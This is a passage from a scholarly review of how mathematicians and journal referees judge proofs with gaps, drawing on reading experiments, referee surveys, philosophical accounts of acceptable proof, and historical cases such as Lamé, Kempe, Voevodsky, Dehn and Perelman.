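Selden and Selden wrote of mathematicians' "remarkably uniform agreement" about which elementary arguments are proofs, but they had not tested this claim. Weber's participants disagreed over an argument that goes straight from n × n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. The argument omits the lemma that if a prime divides a product of two whole numbers, it divides at least one of them. All eight saw that this lemma, a standard theorem, would fill the gap, so they did not dispute that the conclusion was true or that it followed.

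The participants disagreed about what a student could leave out. One reasoned that the exercise would be "silly" for a class that already knew the lemma, so the class probably had not covered it and the student had made an unjustified leap. Two others accepted the argument as mathematics but had reservations about whether a student at this level could use the lemma. The participant who gave no verdict said he would need to know whether the student had seen the theorem before. Weber concludes that they found the task underspecified. They had not been told which results the student could take for granted.

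In a larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a single argument in undergraduate calculus was valid. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected it were more confident in their verdicts. This does not necessarily mean that they were better judges, because someone who rejects a proof has to defend an objection to only one step, while someone who accepts it has to vouch for every step.

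As the title of their article indicates, Inglis and colleagues see the disagreement as a difference in standards. The split between pure and applied mathematicians fits this view, since people in different fields may have learned to expect different amounts of written detail. But fields may also differ in how readily their members notice a particular kind of fault. The interviews about the student's argument are stronger evidence, because every participant named the missing lemma and their verdicts still differed.

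Other evidence suggests that disagreement on this scale is unusual. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as atypical and knew many colleagues might not share their opinion. They largely agreed on the more typical proofs. The study of 109 mathematicians used only one argument, so its result may reflect that argument more than elementary proofs in general.

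### Who wrote the proof

Whether mathematicians accept a claim can also depend on who they think wrote the proof. Weber asked his eight participants whether they would check a mathematician's proof the same way as a student's, and six said no. Four said they would be quicker to assume a dubious claim was wrong if a student had made it. One explained that he would never finish grading if he gave students the same benefit of the doubt he gave his colleagues.

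Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, tested this with nine research-active mathematicians at one university in the eastern United States. They prepared a complete and a shortened proof of each of three propositions. One proposition is that there are 100 consecutive whole numbers with no prime among them. One can prove this by adding each whole number from 2 to 101 separately to 101!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 101. The first sum is divisible by 2, the next by 3, and so on up to the last, which is divisible by 101. The shortened proofs left out small pieces, such as the definition of a new variable.

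The researchers first presented the three shortened proofs as a colleague's lecture material. The mathematicians generally thought they were good, and five said that the gaps were not much of a problem. One thought such a gap would be good in a textbook, because it would make students work out why the step holds. The researchers then presented the same proofs as a student's work and asked for a mark out of ten. Most of the mathematicians were now more critical of them.

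Some of the extra criticism may have had other causes. Everyone saw the colleague's version first, so the student's version got a second reading. Only the student's version had to be marked, which invites readers to look for reasons to deduct points. For two of the three propositions, the complete proof appeared alongside the shortened one, making the omissions easier to spot. An experiment that gave each version to a different group, with the same instructions, would better isolate the effect of the author.

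If the effect is real, it could be a bias, because neither a proof's validity nor the support for its claims depends on whether a student or a professor wrote it. One participant said she had read the colleague's proofs "with an assumption" that they would be correct and good. A reader who assumes this is likely to miss a false step, whatever the author's reasons for leaving out the argument.

It could also be a reasonable inference about the author. If 19 in 20 colleagues who skip a certain step could supply it on request, but only half of the students could, then a grader can draw different conclusions from the same omission about what the writer understands. Several comments fit this reading. One mathematician would have accepted the shortened proof about consecutive numbers from a student in real analysis, but was less convinced by it from a beginner. Another, quoted in *The role of authorial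 context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, accepted serious gaps in a final-year course if the student was using the right concept, but wanted "crystal-clear arguments" in an introduction to proof, because teaching students to write them was the whole purpose of the course.

Relying on an author's competence is sound for judging what the author knows, but less so for judging whether the theorem is true. A competent author can usually fill an enthymematic gap, where they worked out the steps but left them out of the proof. Their competence is weaker evidence about an untraversed gap, where they never worked through the steps. Referees face the same difficulty when they rely on an author's reputation.

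Trust can also lead to more checking. One of Weber's participants said that when he reads a colleague's or a published proof, he assumes the steps are correct and works hard to justify each one to himself, but he is less inclined to work through something odd in a student's proof. He also said he often skips the proofs in journal papers if he is already convinced of the result. All eight mathematicians rejected Weber's foil even though they believed it came from a peer, which suggests that trust has limits, although they had been asked to look for faults.

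### Whether readers could have filled the gaps they passed

A reader's verdict on a step doesn't show whether they could have supplied the missing argument. The studies by Selden and Selden and by Weber come closest to measuring both the verdict and that ability, because they used the same argument with a gap. According to Selden and Selden, filling the gap amounts to proving the theorem. They asked their eight students to prove it at the start of the interview, and two succeeded. By the end, six correctly said that the argument was not a proof, so at least four of those six had not proved the theorem themselves.

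These students could reject the step without having filled the gap themselves. One of them tried to expand the argument on paper, could not get from n × n = 3x to the claim that 3 divides n, and decided that it was probably not a proof. Her verdict was right, but a reader who rejects every step she cannot fill in will also reject sound steps that are too hard for her. To test whether the students could tell a bad omission from an acceptable one, the researchers would have needed to include a proof with a harmless gap that some of the students could not fill. The students had also just read the correct proof, which contains everything needed to fill the gap, so by then they may have been able to do more than their earlier failure suggests.

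By contrast, all eight of Weber's mathematicians could name the lemma that fills the gap, yet five still rejected the argument. Because they could fill the gap, those five knew the claim followed, but they did not think the student had shown it. Davies and colleagues likewise report that all nine of their participants could understand and judge the shortened proofs. But the omissions were small, and the participants were experts reading undergraduate material.

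Much less is known about the steps that readers accept without comment. Weber's participants accepted 122 claims this way, more than half of those he counted. They may have seen the reason for each one immediately. Selden and Selden point out that even a fairly complex inference can happen quickly and outside consciousness, leaving the reader aware only of agreeing. Neither thinking aloud nor eye tracking reliably distinguishes a reader who made the inference from one who simply trusted the text.

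A follow-up task could separate them. After giving a verdict, each reader would write out the missing argument for some of the steps they had accepted, including a few false ones. None of these experiments included such a task, so their results don't show how many of the accepted steps readers could have rebuilt, or how often readers approve a false step that they would have caught by trying to rebuild it.

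## What referees do when they meet a gap

Before a mathematics journal publishes a paper, its editor normally asks another mathematician, the referee, whether the results are interesting and the proofs correct. Referees have weeks to read a paper of 30 or 50 pages, whereas participants in the reading experiments had minutes to read an argument of a few lines. Unlike the participants, referees can also ask the author, through the editor, how a step is supposed to work.

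*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how referees check proofs. Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 people, 87 of them journal editors, and collected about 100 technical reports, in which referees comment on a paper's correctness. Most of the journals the editors discussed rank highly, and the reports came from people willing to share them, so the study may show refereeing that is more careful than usual. It also relies mainly on what people say they do.

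### How much time a referee has

Editors at leading journals often start by asking several mathematicians, usually senior ones, for quick opinions on whether the result matters. If these are favourable, a technical referee, often someone younger, checks the proofs. One editor told Greiffenhagen that older referees tend to skip the proof of a lemma if they can see how to prove it themselves. They have then worked out a proof, at least in outline, without reading the author's version. This protects the journal against publishing a false lemma, but a faulty proof of a true lemma can still get through.

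The interviewees usually spent eight to ten hours on a paper, whereas studies of other disciplines report between two and six. But one mathematician said 50 hours was not unusual, another remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks, and one report mentions several months spent on 53 dense pages. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, asked editors how many hours they expected a referee to spend on checking correctness. The answers ranged from 5 to 80, and many editors declined to give a number because it depends too much on the paper.

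A referee who spends nine hours on a 34-page paper has about 16 minutes for each page. If each page has four gaps, he has at most four minutes for each gap, and less once he has learned the definitions and written the report. Rowland (2024), in *How to referee a math paper*, says he felt he had done a bad job on most of the more than 90 papers he had refereed. A referee is supposed to certify a paper or find an error, but usually he can do neither, because the authors have worked on it for months and he has a few days at most. So he fills his reports with other remarks, such as that the title is misleading.

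Most papers get only one technical referee. Many editors consider a second report a waste of scarce effort, and one said that for some papers perhaps five people in the world could follow all the details. If the only referee approves a faulty step, nobody else is likely to examine it before publication.

### Finding the steps worth checking

Many of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that they do not read a paper line by line. They look for the structure of the proof and then for the difficult steps. One described separating the steps that known techniques could plausibly handle from those that the interviewee had no idea how to do. This interviewee spent most of the time on the second group and did not check some of the first at all, because those steps seemed plausible and the interviewee could have done them if necessary.

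Experts on a well-known problem can often predict where a proof will be difficult. One interviewee would open a 70-page paper at page 37 because they had thought about the problem before and knew the decisive argument had to be there.

Referees also check more closely when something makes them suspicious. A lemma may be stronger than related results would suggest, or the techniques may look too weak for the theorem. Sometimes the amount of detail suddenly drops, which one interviewee took as a reason to check every word. Referees check plausible parts much less closely. An interviewee who had recently refereed a 34-page paper found the first part excellent and "simply believed the second part".

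Line Andersen found the same pattern when she interviewed seven or eight mathematicians in Denmark about their refereeing. They compared each result with what they already knew and usually checked in detail only what surprised them or looked suspicious. Andersen thinks journals can justifiably rely on one referee who works like this. She also argues that refereeing limits how many intentional gaps of certain kinds get into print.

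This is a sensible way to spend nine hours if referees can tell which steps are risky. A referee who has worked on the problem knows where other attempts failed, and so where to expect trouble. But the errors an author misses are often in steps that looked routine, and those steps may also look routine to a referee with the same training.

Referees may also misdescribe how they read. Inglis and Alcock (2018) cite a survey in which 92% of mathematicians said they commonly skim a proof in a respected journal for its main ideas before reading it properly. Eye recordings made with short arguments showed no sign of skimming. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* reports the same result, even though its participants read entire research papers. Reading a paper is a different task from refereeing it, so the recordings do not refute what referees told Greiffenhagen, but they are a good reason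 to treat such descriptions with some caution.

### When the referee cannot follow a step

Almost every referee's report lists typing errors and trivial slips, sometimes over several pages. Mistakes that destroy the main result are rare, according to Greiffenhagen's interviewees. Referees complain much more often that the text does not give enough detail.

In some of these complaints, the referee has no particular doubt about the argument but thinks it leaves too much work to the reader. In more serious cases, the referee has tried to rebuild a step and failed. One referee suspected that a theorem was true but could not understand one place in its proof, and warned that a main result of the paper would collapse if the argument failed there.

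A referee who is stuck often cannot tell whether the theorem is false, the text is incomplete, or someone else would find the step obvious. One referee, who had come to see the cases as straightforward, wrote in a second report, "I'm not sure why I objected to this proof before!" If the editor had rejected the paper after the first report, the author would have suffered for a difficulty that the referee later overcame.

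The author can usually fill the gap by writing out the step more carefully. Andrew Wiles easily answered most of the questions that his referee Nick Katz emailed him about his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but one exposed a fundamental flaw. Filling a gap can also force changes elsewhere in the paper that open a new one. After two or three rounds, referees start to lose patience. An editor described a "three strikes" rule to one interviewee: if a referee who has put in that much time still can't tell whether the result is true, the journal rejects the paper, even if nobody has found an error.

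Authors who cannot fill a gap sometimes withdraw the paper, though the theorem may still be true. One interviewee withdrew a paper from a leading journal after finding a serious mistake that the referee had missed, and someone else proved the same result two years later.

Occasionally a referee still doubts an argument that the author believes is complete, but cannot point to a false statement. One interviewee and a colleague had worked for several weeks on a paper they did not believe and had still not found a mistake. An editor who asked for quick opinions on another paper got no replies, and learned at a party that specialists doubted the result but had not yet found an error. These doubts were not in print, so an outsider who wanted to use the result would not have known about them.

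In a deadlock, the author is usually at a disadvantage. Geist and colleagues describe rejection as the default at mathematics journals, because an editor needs positive reasons to accept a paper and very rarely overrules a referee who recommends rejection. Editors in neighbouring fields have sometimes overruled such referees. In 1953 the economics journal *Econometrica* was considering a paper in which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under certain conditions, an economy has prices at which supply meets demand. An associate editor had picked the mathematician Cecil Phipps to check the mathematics thoroughly, and Phipps strongly objected to publication. The journal accepted the paper anyway, and economists soon accepted the theorem. The journal had relied on another referee's report, which was a few lines long with four typographical corrections, and on a detailed comment by the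 associate editor, who had decided not to check the mathematics thoroughly himself.

### What the surveys add

Interviews show how referees think about their work, but not how common each habit is. Geist and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 27 editors in 2009. Only 13 replied, so the figures are rough at best. Of the eleven who said how much a referee should check, six wanted every proof checked in detail and five wanted some proofs checked in detail. One of the six added that, realistically, they would be happy to find a referee who checked some proofs. On average, the editors thought 52.3% of referees did a good job of checking correctness. The average was 61.3% among editors of top journals and 42.5% among editors of mid-level journals, but each of these two averages comes from at most four people.

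Editors do not see the checking, so they have to estimate from the reports how much was done. Some referees certify that everything is correct, and others admit that they did not check every detail. A confident report may follow weeks of reconstructing missing steps or an afternoon of recognising familiar techniques. Greiffenhagen quotes an editor who usually publishes a paper "grudgingly" when an unsatisfactory report arrives after a long wait. Under the American Mathematical Society's guidelines, a referee need only be "reasonably convinced" of a paper's accuracy, so how much to check is largely up to the referee.

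We can also assess refereeing by how often two referees reach the same decision. Mathematics journals rarely use two referees per paper, so Geist and colleagues studied one mathematics conference and seven in theoretical computer science, where the main results are also theorems. They picked two referees for each paper at random and calculated kappa, which is 0 if referees agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 for the mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 for the computer science conferences. It averaged 0.13 for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences.

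The agreement between referees is encouraging, but it is about whether to accept a paper and does not show that they checked the proofs. Two referees who only read the introduction and recognised a respected author might also agree. Computer science conferences give referees three or four weeks and allow them to say that they did not follow the arguments.

In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos report a survey with direct questions about trust. The first three rows of the table show how 118 mathematicians answered questions about published proofs, and the last row shows how 54 with refereeing experience answered a question about refereeing.

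| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| I commonly believe a published proof because it is in an academic journal | 72% | 12% |
| The quality of a respected journal commonly makes me more confident in a proof | 67% | 17% |
| I am commonly very confident in a proof in a respected journal because I trust its author | 83% | 7% |
| When refereeing, I am commonly very confident in a proof because I trust its author | 39% | 41% |

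Referees seem to rely less on the author's name than ordinary readers do. This fits the conclusion of the 2014 survey article *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* that refereeing differs substantially from reading published proofs. Mathematicians mostly read published proofs for insight and assume they are correct. The comparison is imperfect because more than half of the 118 mathematicians surveyed had never refereed a paper, and people with more experience may trust authors less in any setting. In an experiment that Weber and colleagues describe, a famous author's name made an informal argument more persuasive to mathematicians but had no such effect on simple proofs.

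Greiffenhagen's interviews help explain why the 54 were so divided. Referees trust an author in fields where that author has a good record, and read more closely when the author moves into a new one. Some authors have a reputation for mistakes. Editors also defend trust on practical grounds, since refereeing would break down if every paper got the scrutiny they think a new PhD's paper needs. They know that trust is risky, and one worried about very good mathematicians who write difficult, technical papers, where everyone believes the theorem but the proof goes wrong in a deep and subtle way.

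Dreher and Heinze (2018), in *Mathematicians' criteria for accepting theorems and proofs*, surveyed a more senior group, 243 mathematicians who had attended workshops at the German research institute in Oberwolfach. They asked when participants assume a theorem is valid in their daily work, not when they are refereeing. Participants agreed most strongly that they do so when they have verified the proof step by step. They agreed moderately with three other reasons: they had checked part of the proof, it had been published in a refereed journal, and they believed enough other mathematicians had checked it.

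The strong support for step-by-step verification means that such a check would be enough to convince someone, not that many people carry one out. A minority rejected every other ground for being convinced. The rest split almost evenly between those who trusted their own partial checks more than journals and those who trusted journals more.

Full professors relied less on journals than postdocs did, and Dreher and Heinze suggest that refereeing may have made them sceptical. Participants who had never refereed did trust journals about one standard deviation more than those who had refereed at least three times. But only seven participants had never refereed, and they may well have differed in age and seniority too. Dreher and Heinze also warn that participants may have given the answers they thought sounded respectable. If so, participants could rely on journals and colleagues more than the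 survey shows.

### Why a proof with gaps might still justify belief

Mathematicians sometimes accept a proof even though, as far as its author knows, nobody has worked through all of it. Fallis calls the parts nobody has worked through universally untraversed gaps. So when a published proof justifies belief in its theorem, the reason can't always be that somebody worked through every inference and left some out of the text.

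Referees may not fill such gaps. Suppose a proof has 40 gaps and its author has worked through all but the four most routine. A referee who fills 12 gaps at random will reach about one of those four on average, but a referee who picks the 12 least routine will reach none. Author and referee may also rely on each other to check the proof. Some of Greiffenhagen's interviewees complained about younger authors who wait for a journal's verdict before trusting their own results, while referees reason that correctness is the author's responsibility.

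None of the interviewees suggested that authors deliberately skip steps they doubt. A skipped step is therefore more likely to be one the author feels sure of, and such steps may nearly always be correct. That is a reason to believe the theorem, but it depends on experience with similar steps and on the author's judgement as well as on the written argument.

#### Transferability

The philosopher Easwaran argues that an acceptable proof must be transferable, meaning that it can convince a typical expert without outside evidence. It may have gaps, as long as experts can see them and still be convinced.

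This requirement helps explain why mathematicians reject some arguments that are very unlikely to be wrong. A computer can test whether a large number is prime by using randomly chosen smaller numbers. With a standard test, a number that is not prime has less than a one in a trillion chance of passing 20 rounds. But a reader has to trust that the author chose the numbers at random and did not repeat the test until it gave the desired result. A reader who can fill the gap in a proof does not need to trust the author in this way.

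Referees' complaints fit this account well. A referee who says they can't follow a step has tried and failed to be convinced by the text, and the author then adds to it until the referee is convinced. Approvals fit less well, since a referee may accept a section on the strength of its author's record, which is evidence from outside the proof. In Easwaran's defence, a proof is transferable if the text *could* convince experts, even if something else convinced the referee. But then the referee's approval does not establish that the proof is transferable. A referee who skips a step because it looks doable is predicting that it could be rebuilt, and may be wrong when a lemma looks routine but is false.

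Long proofs raise a further problem. Most people who use a theorem with a very long proof will have to take someone's word for it, even if an expert could become convinced by reading the proof. Geist and colleagues quote the mathematician Thomas Hales on a fundamental theorem by Almgren, whose preprint is 1,728 pages long. Hales would consider himself very fortunate to work through it in a year, and he wonders whether the reputations of the author and editors are reason enough to cite it.

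#### Fixability

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell observe that mathematicians sometimes accept proofs with real mistakes. They call a proof fixable if other experts could correct its mistakes without significant new mathematics. D'Alessandro argues that this conflicts with transferability. When a gap is harmless, a knowledgeable reader can see what is missing and supply it with little creativity. A serious mistake may be hard to notice, and the reader then has to search for a repair, often without knowing whether one exists. The text and a typical expert's prior knowledge may not be enough for that, so the proof is not transferable. If mathematicians accept it anyway, acceptable proofs need not be transferable.

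D'Alessandro proposes a weaker requirement, which he calls corrigibility. A proof should be correct in outline, and the relevant experts should be able to fix whatever is wrong with it. The first condition is needed because a calculus student who half remembers a textbook proof might hand in a few confused lines that any lecturer could repair without new mathematics, but that nobody would call an acceptable proof.

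Referees describe something close to corrigibility, since they check the outline and the difficult places and assume any other problems are small. One of Greiffenhagen's editors thought a paper by an author with a good record could be of interest even if it contained a technical mistake. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, also treats publication as provisional. It awards the prize only after at least two years have passed since the solution appeared and mathematicians around the world have come to accept it.

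Referees ask authors to write out even steps they do not suspect of being wrong. That would be unnecessary if a paper only had to be repairable by other experts. Referees also cannot know whether a mistake nobody has noticed will be repairable. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, discusses flawed proofs that mathematicians could correct because the plan was robust enough, and accepted proofs that were fundamentally wrong. Both kinds presumably seemed correct in outline to the people who first accepted them.

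#### Formal proofs as the standard

Hamami calls the link between rigour and formal proofs the standard view. The referees in Greiffenhagen's study do not describe translating anything into a formal language, but a passage Hamami quotes from Bourbaki sounds closer to what they do. According to Bourbaki, when doubts arise about a text, mathematicians correct it by writing versions closer and closer to a formal text, until the general opinion is that going further would be superfluous. An author who expands a step at a referee's request is doing a small part of this, and often one or two rounds are enough.

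As Bourbaki describes it, mathematicians use their own judgement to decide when to stop adding detail, and they normally stop long before they have a formal proof. So a referee who approves a paper is at most predicting that someone could complete the translation into a formal proof. The referee bases this prediction on having followed the difficult parts and recognised the techniques in the rest, which is also the evidence that the proof is transferable. The standard view does help explain why an author's inability to expand a disputed step is worrying. If nobody can write even a slightly more detailed version, there is less reason to think that a formal one exists.

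### More papers than referees can check

Most of Greiffenhagen's editors thought that refereeing still worked reasonably well, but many described it as strained by too many papers and too few referees. A few thought it was collapsing. D'Alessandro cites figures from 2020 showing a median time from submission to acceptance of more than a year and a half at journals such as *Annals of Mathematics* and *Acta Mathematica*. If referees spent twice as long on checking, he argues, the process might break down, and few young mathematicians could wait that long for a decision. He also expects the benefit to be limited, because mathematicians recheck important results when they use them, and errors in papers that nobody uses do little harm.

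This argument is weaker for results that only a few people use. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees was listening to a doctoral student present a result at the blackboard when he realised that it could not be true. The student's own calculations were right, but they relied on a published paper that contained a mistake. A closer check by that paper's referee might have taken a few more hours and saved the student much more time.

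Papers written with the help of language models add to referees' work if they take less time to write but just as long to check. Referees may also find it harder to decide which steps to check. A sudden drop in detail can show that a human author was hurried or unsure, but a model may write a false step as fluently as a true one. An author's record in a field is also weaker evidence that a paper is correct if a model supplied part of the argument. Referees would then have to rebuild more steps to be equally confident, and could check a smaller share of the proof in eight to ten hours.

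## Published proofs that rested on an unstated lemma

Some of the steps that referees approve without working through them depend on a lemma that nobody has stated or proved. The lemma may later turn out to be false, true but provable only in a long paper, or provable in one sentence. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whom Greiffenhagen quotes, thought that finding a mistake in an ordinary proof takes as much insight and luck as finding a proof. In most of the famous cases, though, the person who found the mistake could not repair it at the time, and the repair took years or decades longer.

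### Lemmas that were false

On 1 March 1847 Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy of Sciences that he had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. For odd n, he used complex numbers whose nth power is 1 to split xⁿ + yⁿ into n factors. Because their product is the nth power zⁿ, Lamé concluded that if the factors have no common divisor, each must also be an nth power.

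The same reasoning is sound for positive whole numbers. For example, 4 and 9 have no common divisor greater than 1, their product 36 is a square, and both are squares. This works because every whole number greater than 1 breaks up into primes in only one way. Lamé needed the same lemma, unique factorisation, for his complex numbers, but he had not proved it.

Unique factorisation fails among the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. For example, 6 = 2 × 3, but also 6 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be factored further. Lamé's step also fails there. The square (1 + √−5)² equals −4 + 2√−5, which is 2 × (−2 + √−5). 2 and −2 + √−5 have no common divisor apart from 1 and −1, but neither is a square. If 2 were the square of a + b√−5, then a² + 5b² would have to equal 2, which is impossible for whole numbers.

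Lamé worked in other number systems, built from the nth roots of 1. The lemma, unique factorisation, holds there for every prime n up to 19 and first fails at 23, so trying a few small exponents would not have exposed the failure. Joseph Liouville, who spoke after Lamé at the same meeting, asked whether anyone had proved the lemma for these numbers, not knowing that it was false. Ernst Kummer knew, and wrote to him within three months. Kummer also had a partial repair, his theory of "ideal" numbers, which restores a form of unique factorisation. He used it to prove Fermat's theorem for many exponents, including every prime from 3 to 97 except 37, 59 and 67. No one proved the theorem for all exponents until Andrew Wiles did in the 1990s, by a different method.

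Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for longer before anyone found its error. Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. Kempe set that region aside, coloured the rest of the map, and then tried to free a colour for the missing region. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he swapped two colours throughout a connected patch of the map, for example turning red regions green and green ones red. In the hardest case he needed two such swaps. Each swap works on its own because a chain of regions in the other two colours stops it from spreading too far. Kempe assumed without saying so that both swaps also work together, but one can break the chain that contains the other.

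In 1890, Percy Heawood published a map with 25 regions on which the two colour swaps in Kempe's proof give neighbouring regions the same colour. Kempe's proof had stood for 11 years, as had another faulty proof by Peter Tait, according to *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021). Heawood did not know whether four colours were enough, but he saved enough of Kempe's argument to prove that five always are. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken gave the first correct proof for four colours in 1976, using some of Kempe's ideas and a computer check of 1,834 configurations.

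In *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014) described a false lemma in a paper he had written in 1992–93. He and two colleagues had built on that paper an approach to motivic cohomology, a theory that attaches algebraic invariants to shapes defined by polynomial equations. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on the subject while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a key lemma was false as stated. He proved a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for all the applications, and the corrected version appeared in 2006.

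Voevodsky thought the seminars missed the error because hardly anyone checks a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments already known to be correct. Greiffenhagen's interviewees, most of them journal editors, described refereeing in much the same way. In this case, the false lemma escaped notice because it looked familiar.

Another of Voevodsky's papers, written with Mikhail Kapranov and published in 1989, had a false main theorem. Carlos Simpson posted an argument in 1998 which implied that the theorem was false, but he could not say where the proof went wrong. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and had convinced each other that it did not apply. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the mistake was in the paper or in the counterexample. According to Voevodsky, other researchers stopped using the result, but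 nobody challenged him or Kapranov, and he went on believing it until the autumn of 2013. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* page for Voevodsky now carries a warning that Simpson showed the theorem to be false.

Simpson's counterexample was enough to reject the theorem, and he did not have to rebuild the proof to find it. But it did less to change the authors' minds than a faulty line would have, because they could still believe that every step in their argument was sound.

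### Lemmas that were hard to supply

Spencer Bloch published a founding paper in Voevodsky's field in 1986, and Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma. Nobody could fix that proof, which left almost all of the paper's claims without support. A new proof, made public in 1993, replaced one paragraph with 30 pages of complex arguments, and mathematicians took many more years to accept it as correct.

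#### Dehn's lemma

In 1910 Max Dehn published a lemma about discs in three-dimensional spaces. Dehn's lemma is that if a flexible disc passes through itself in places but has no crossings on or near its edge, then some other disc has the same edge and no crossings at all. Rowe, in *Max Dehn and Helmut Kneser in 1929*, describes Dehn's argument as fairly complicated cutting and pasting. Dehn cut the disc along its crossings and joined the pieces differently, and his proof depended on this removing every crossing.

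Nearly two decades later Helmuth Kneser pointed out that Dehn had not shown this. His note appeared in 1929, although Papakyriakopoulos (1958) and the MacTutor biography of Dehn date the discovery to 1928. Others may have noticed the gap earlier, since Rowe mentions a survey by B. L. van der Waerden, written soon afterwards, which oddly remarks that it had long been known. If so, specialists knew of a gap that readers could not have learned about from the published literature.

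Neither Kneser nor Dehn could fill the gap. In the 1930s Ingebrigt Johansson proved that if the lemma holds in all orientable spaces, roughly those in which a left hand cannot become a right hand by moving around, then it also holds in non-orientable ones. Christos Papakyriakopoulos proved the orientable case in the summer of 1956 and published his proof the next year, in a 26-page paper that also proved a theorem about knots. His main tool was a "tower" of larger spaces, in which he could remove crossings and then carry the result back down.

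Within about a year of the tower's introduction, *A proof and extension of Dehn's lemma* (Shapiro and Whitehead, 1958) used it to give a simpler and much shorter proof. The whole article is five pages long, including a generalisation to surfaces with several edges. The length of the missing argument is therefore a poor guide to how hard it was to find. A topologist today could rebuild Dehn's step from a textbook, but for 27 years after Kneser's note nobody could, however carefully they read Dehn's paper.

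#### Poincaré and Wiles

A checker's question exposed a gap in the essay that won Henri Poincaré a prize from the King of Sweden. The essay was about the motion of three bodies under gravity. Brent recounts that Edvard Phragmén, who was preparing it for the press, asked Poincaré about some passages he found hard to understand. In December 1889 Poincaré admitted a mistake that destroyed his claimed proof that the solar system is stable. The journal had to recall copies it had already sent out. The corrected essay was about twice as long, and Poincaré paid extra costs greater than his prize money. While correcting it, he discovered what mathematicians now call chaos.

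Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. One step needed an upper bound on the size of a Selmer group, but the method he had adapted from Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach did not provide one. Emailed questions from a referee, Nick Katz, led Wiles to discover the gap. He worked on it alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. They were almost ready to give up in September 1994, when Wiles, trying to explain why the method failed, realised that it would make one of his earlier approaches work.

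The repaired proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appeared in 1995 as two papers totalling about 129 pages, according to Bailey's *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Katz and Phragmén asked authors to explain steps they could not follow, which takes less ability than filling in those steps. This worked because both authors took the questions seriously and could find the fault themselves.

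#### Quasithin groups

Finite simple groups are to finite groups roughly what primes are to whole numbers. Around a hundred mathematicians contributed to a proof that a certain list of these groups is complete, and Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was finished. He believed that somebody else had dealt with one case, a family called the quasithin groups, but the only treatment was an incomplete, unpublished manuscript of about 800 pages by Geoffrey Mason.

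Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith started again and published a full treatment in 2004, in two volumes of about 1,200 pages. Four years later, Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon dealt with another, much smaller case that the proof had omitted because of a calculation error. Hardly anyone can check how all the parts of a proof this size fit together. The quasithin case was an untraversed gap in Fallis's sense, and a reader who trusted the announcement could not have seen it from the finished parts.

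#### Perelman's papers

Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture had many omissions and survived them. The conjecture says that a closed three-dimensional space in which every loop shrinks to a point must be a three-dimensional sphere. Perelman posted three papers online in 2002 and 2003, of 39, 22 and 7 pages, and never submitted them to a journal. Three pairs of mathematicians then wrote out the argument in detail:

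| Authors | What they covered | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Bruce Kleiner and John Lott | Perelman's first two papers (61 pages) | 269 pages |
| Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu | The Poincaré conjecture and a more general one | 328 pages |
| John Morgan and Gang Tian | The Poincaré conjecture | 521 pages |

The expansions of Perelman's papers are four to eight times as long as the originals, partly because they include background he could assume his readers knew. Kleiner and Lott found some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but Perelman's own methods were enough to fix them all. Experts took about three years to become convinced of this. A referee who rejected every proof with this many gaps would have rejected one of the most important proofs of the century, but a few days would not have been enough to tell whether the gaps could be filled.

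### A harmless omission in Euclid

The first proposition of Euclid's *Elements* constructs a triangle with three equal sides on a given line AB. Euclid draws a circle around A that passes through B and another around B that passes through A. He then takes a point C where the circles cross and joins it to A and B. AB is a radius of both circles, AC is a radius of the first, and BC is a radius of the second, so all three sides are equal.

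None of Euclid's stated assumptions guarantees that the circles around A and B cross at a point C. Suppose that A is (0, 0), B is (1, 0), and the plane contains only points with rational coordinates. C would have to be at height √3/2, which is irrational, so the two circles have no point in common. Nineteenth-century geometers filled the gap with explicit axioms. One sufficient axiom is that a circle with one point inside another circle and one point outside it must cross it. The circle around B passes through A, which is inside the circle around A, and through (2, 0), which is outside it, so C exists.

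This gap went unrepaired for more than two thousand years but seems to have misled nobody about triangles. Any reader could supply the missing claim from the diagram, and the claim was true of the plane that Euclid and his readers had in mind. The gap mattered only once mathematicians began asking which assumptions a theorem depends on, and adding one axiom repaired it.

### Gaps still in dispute

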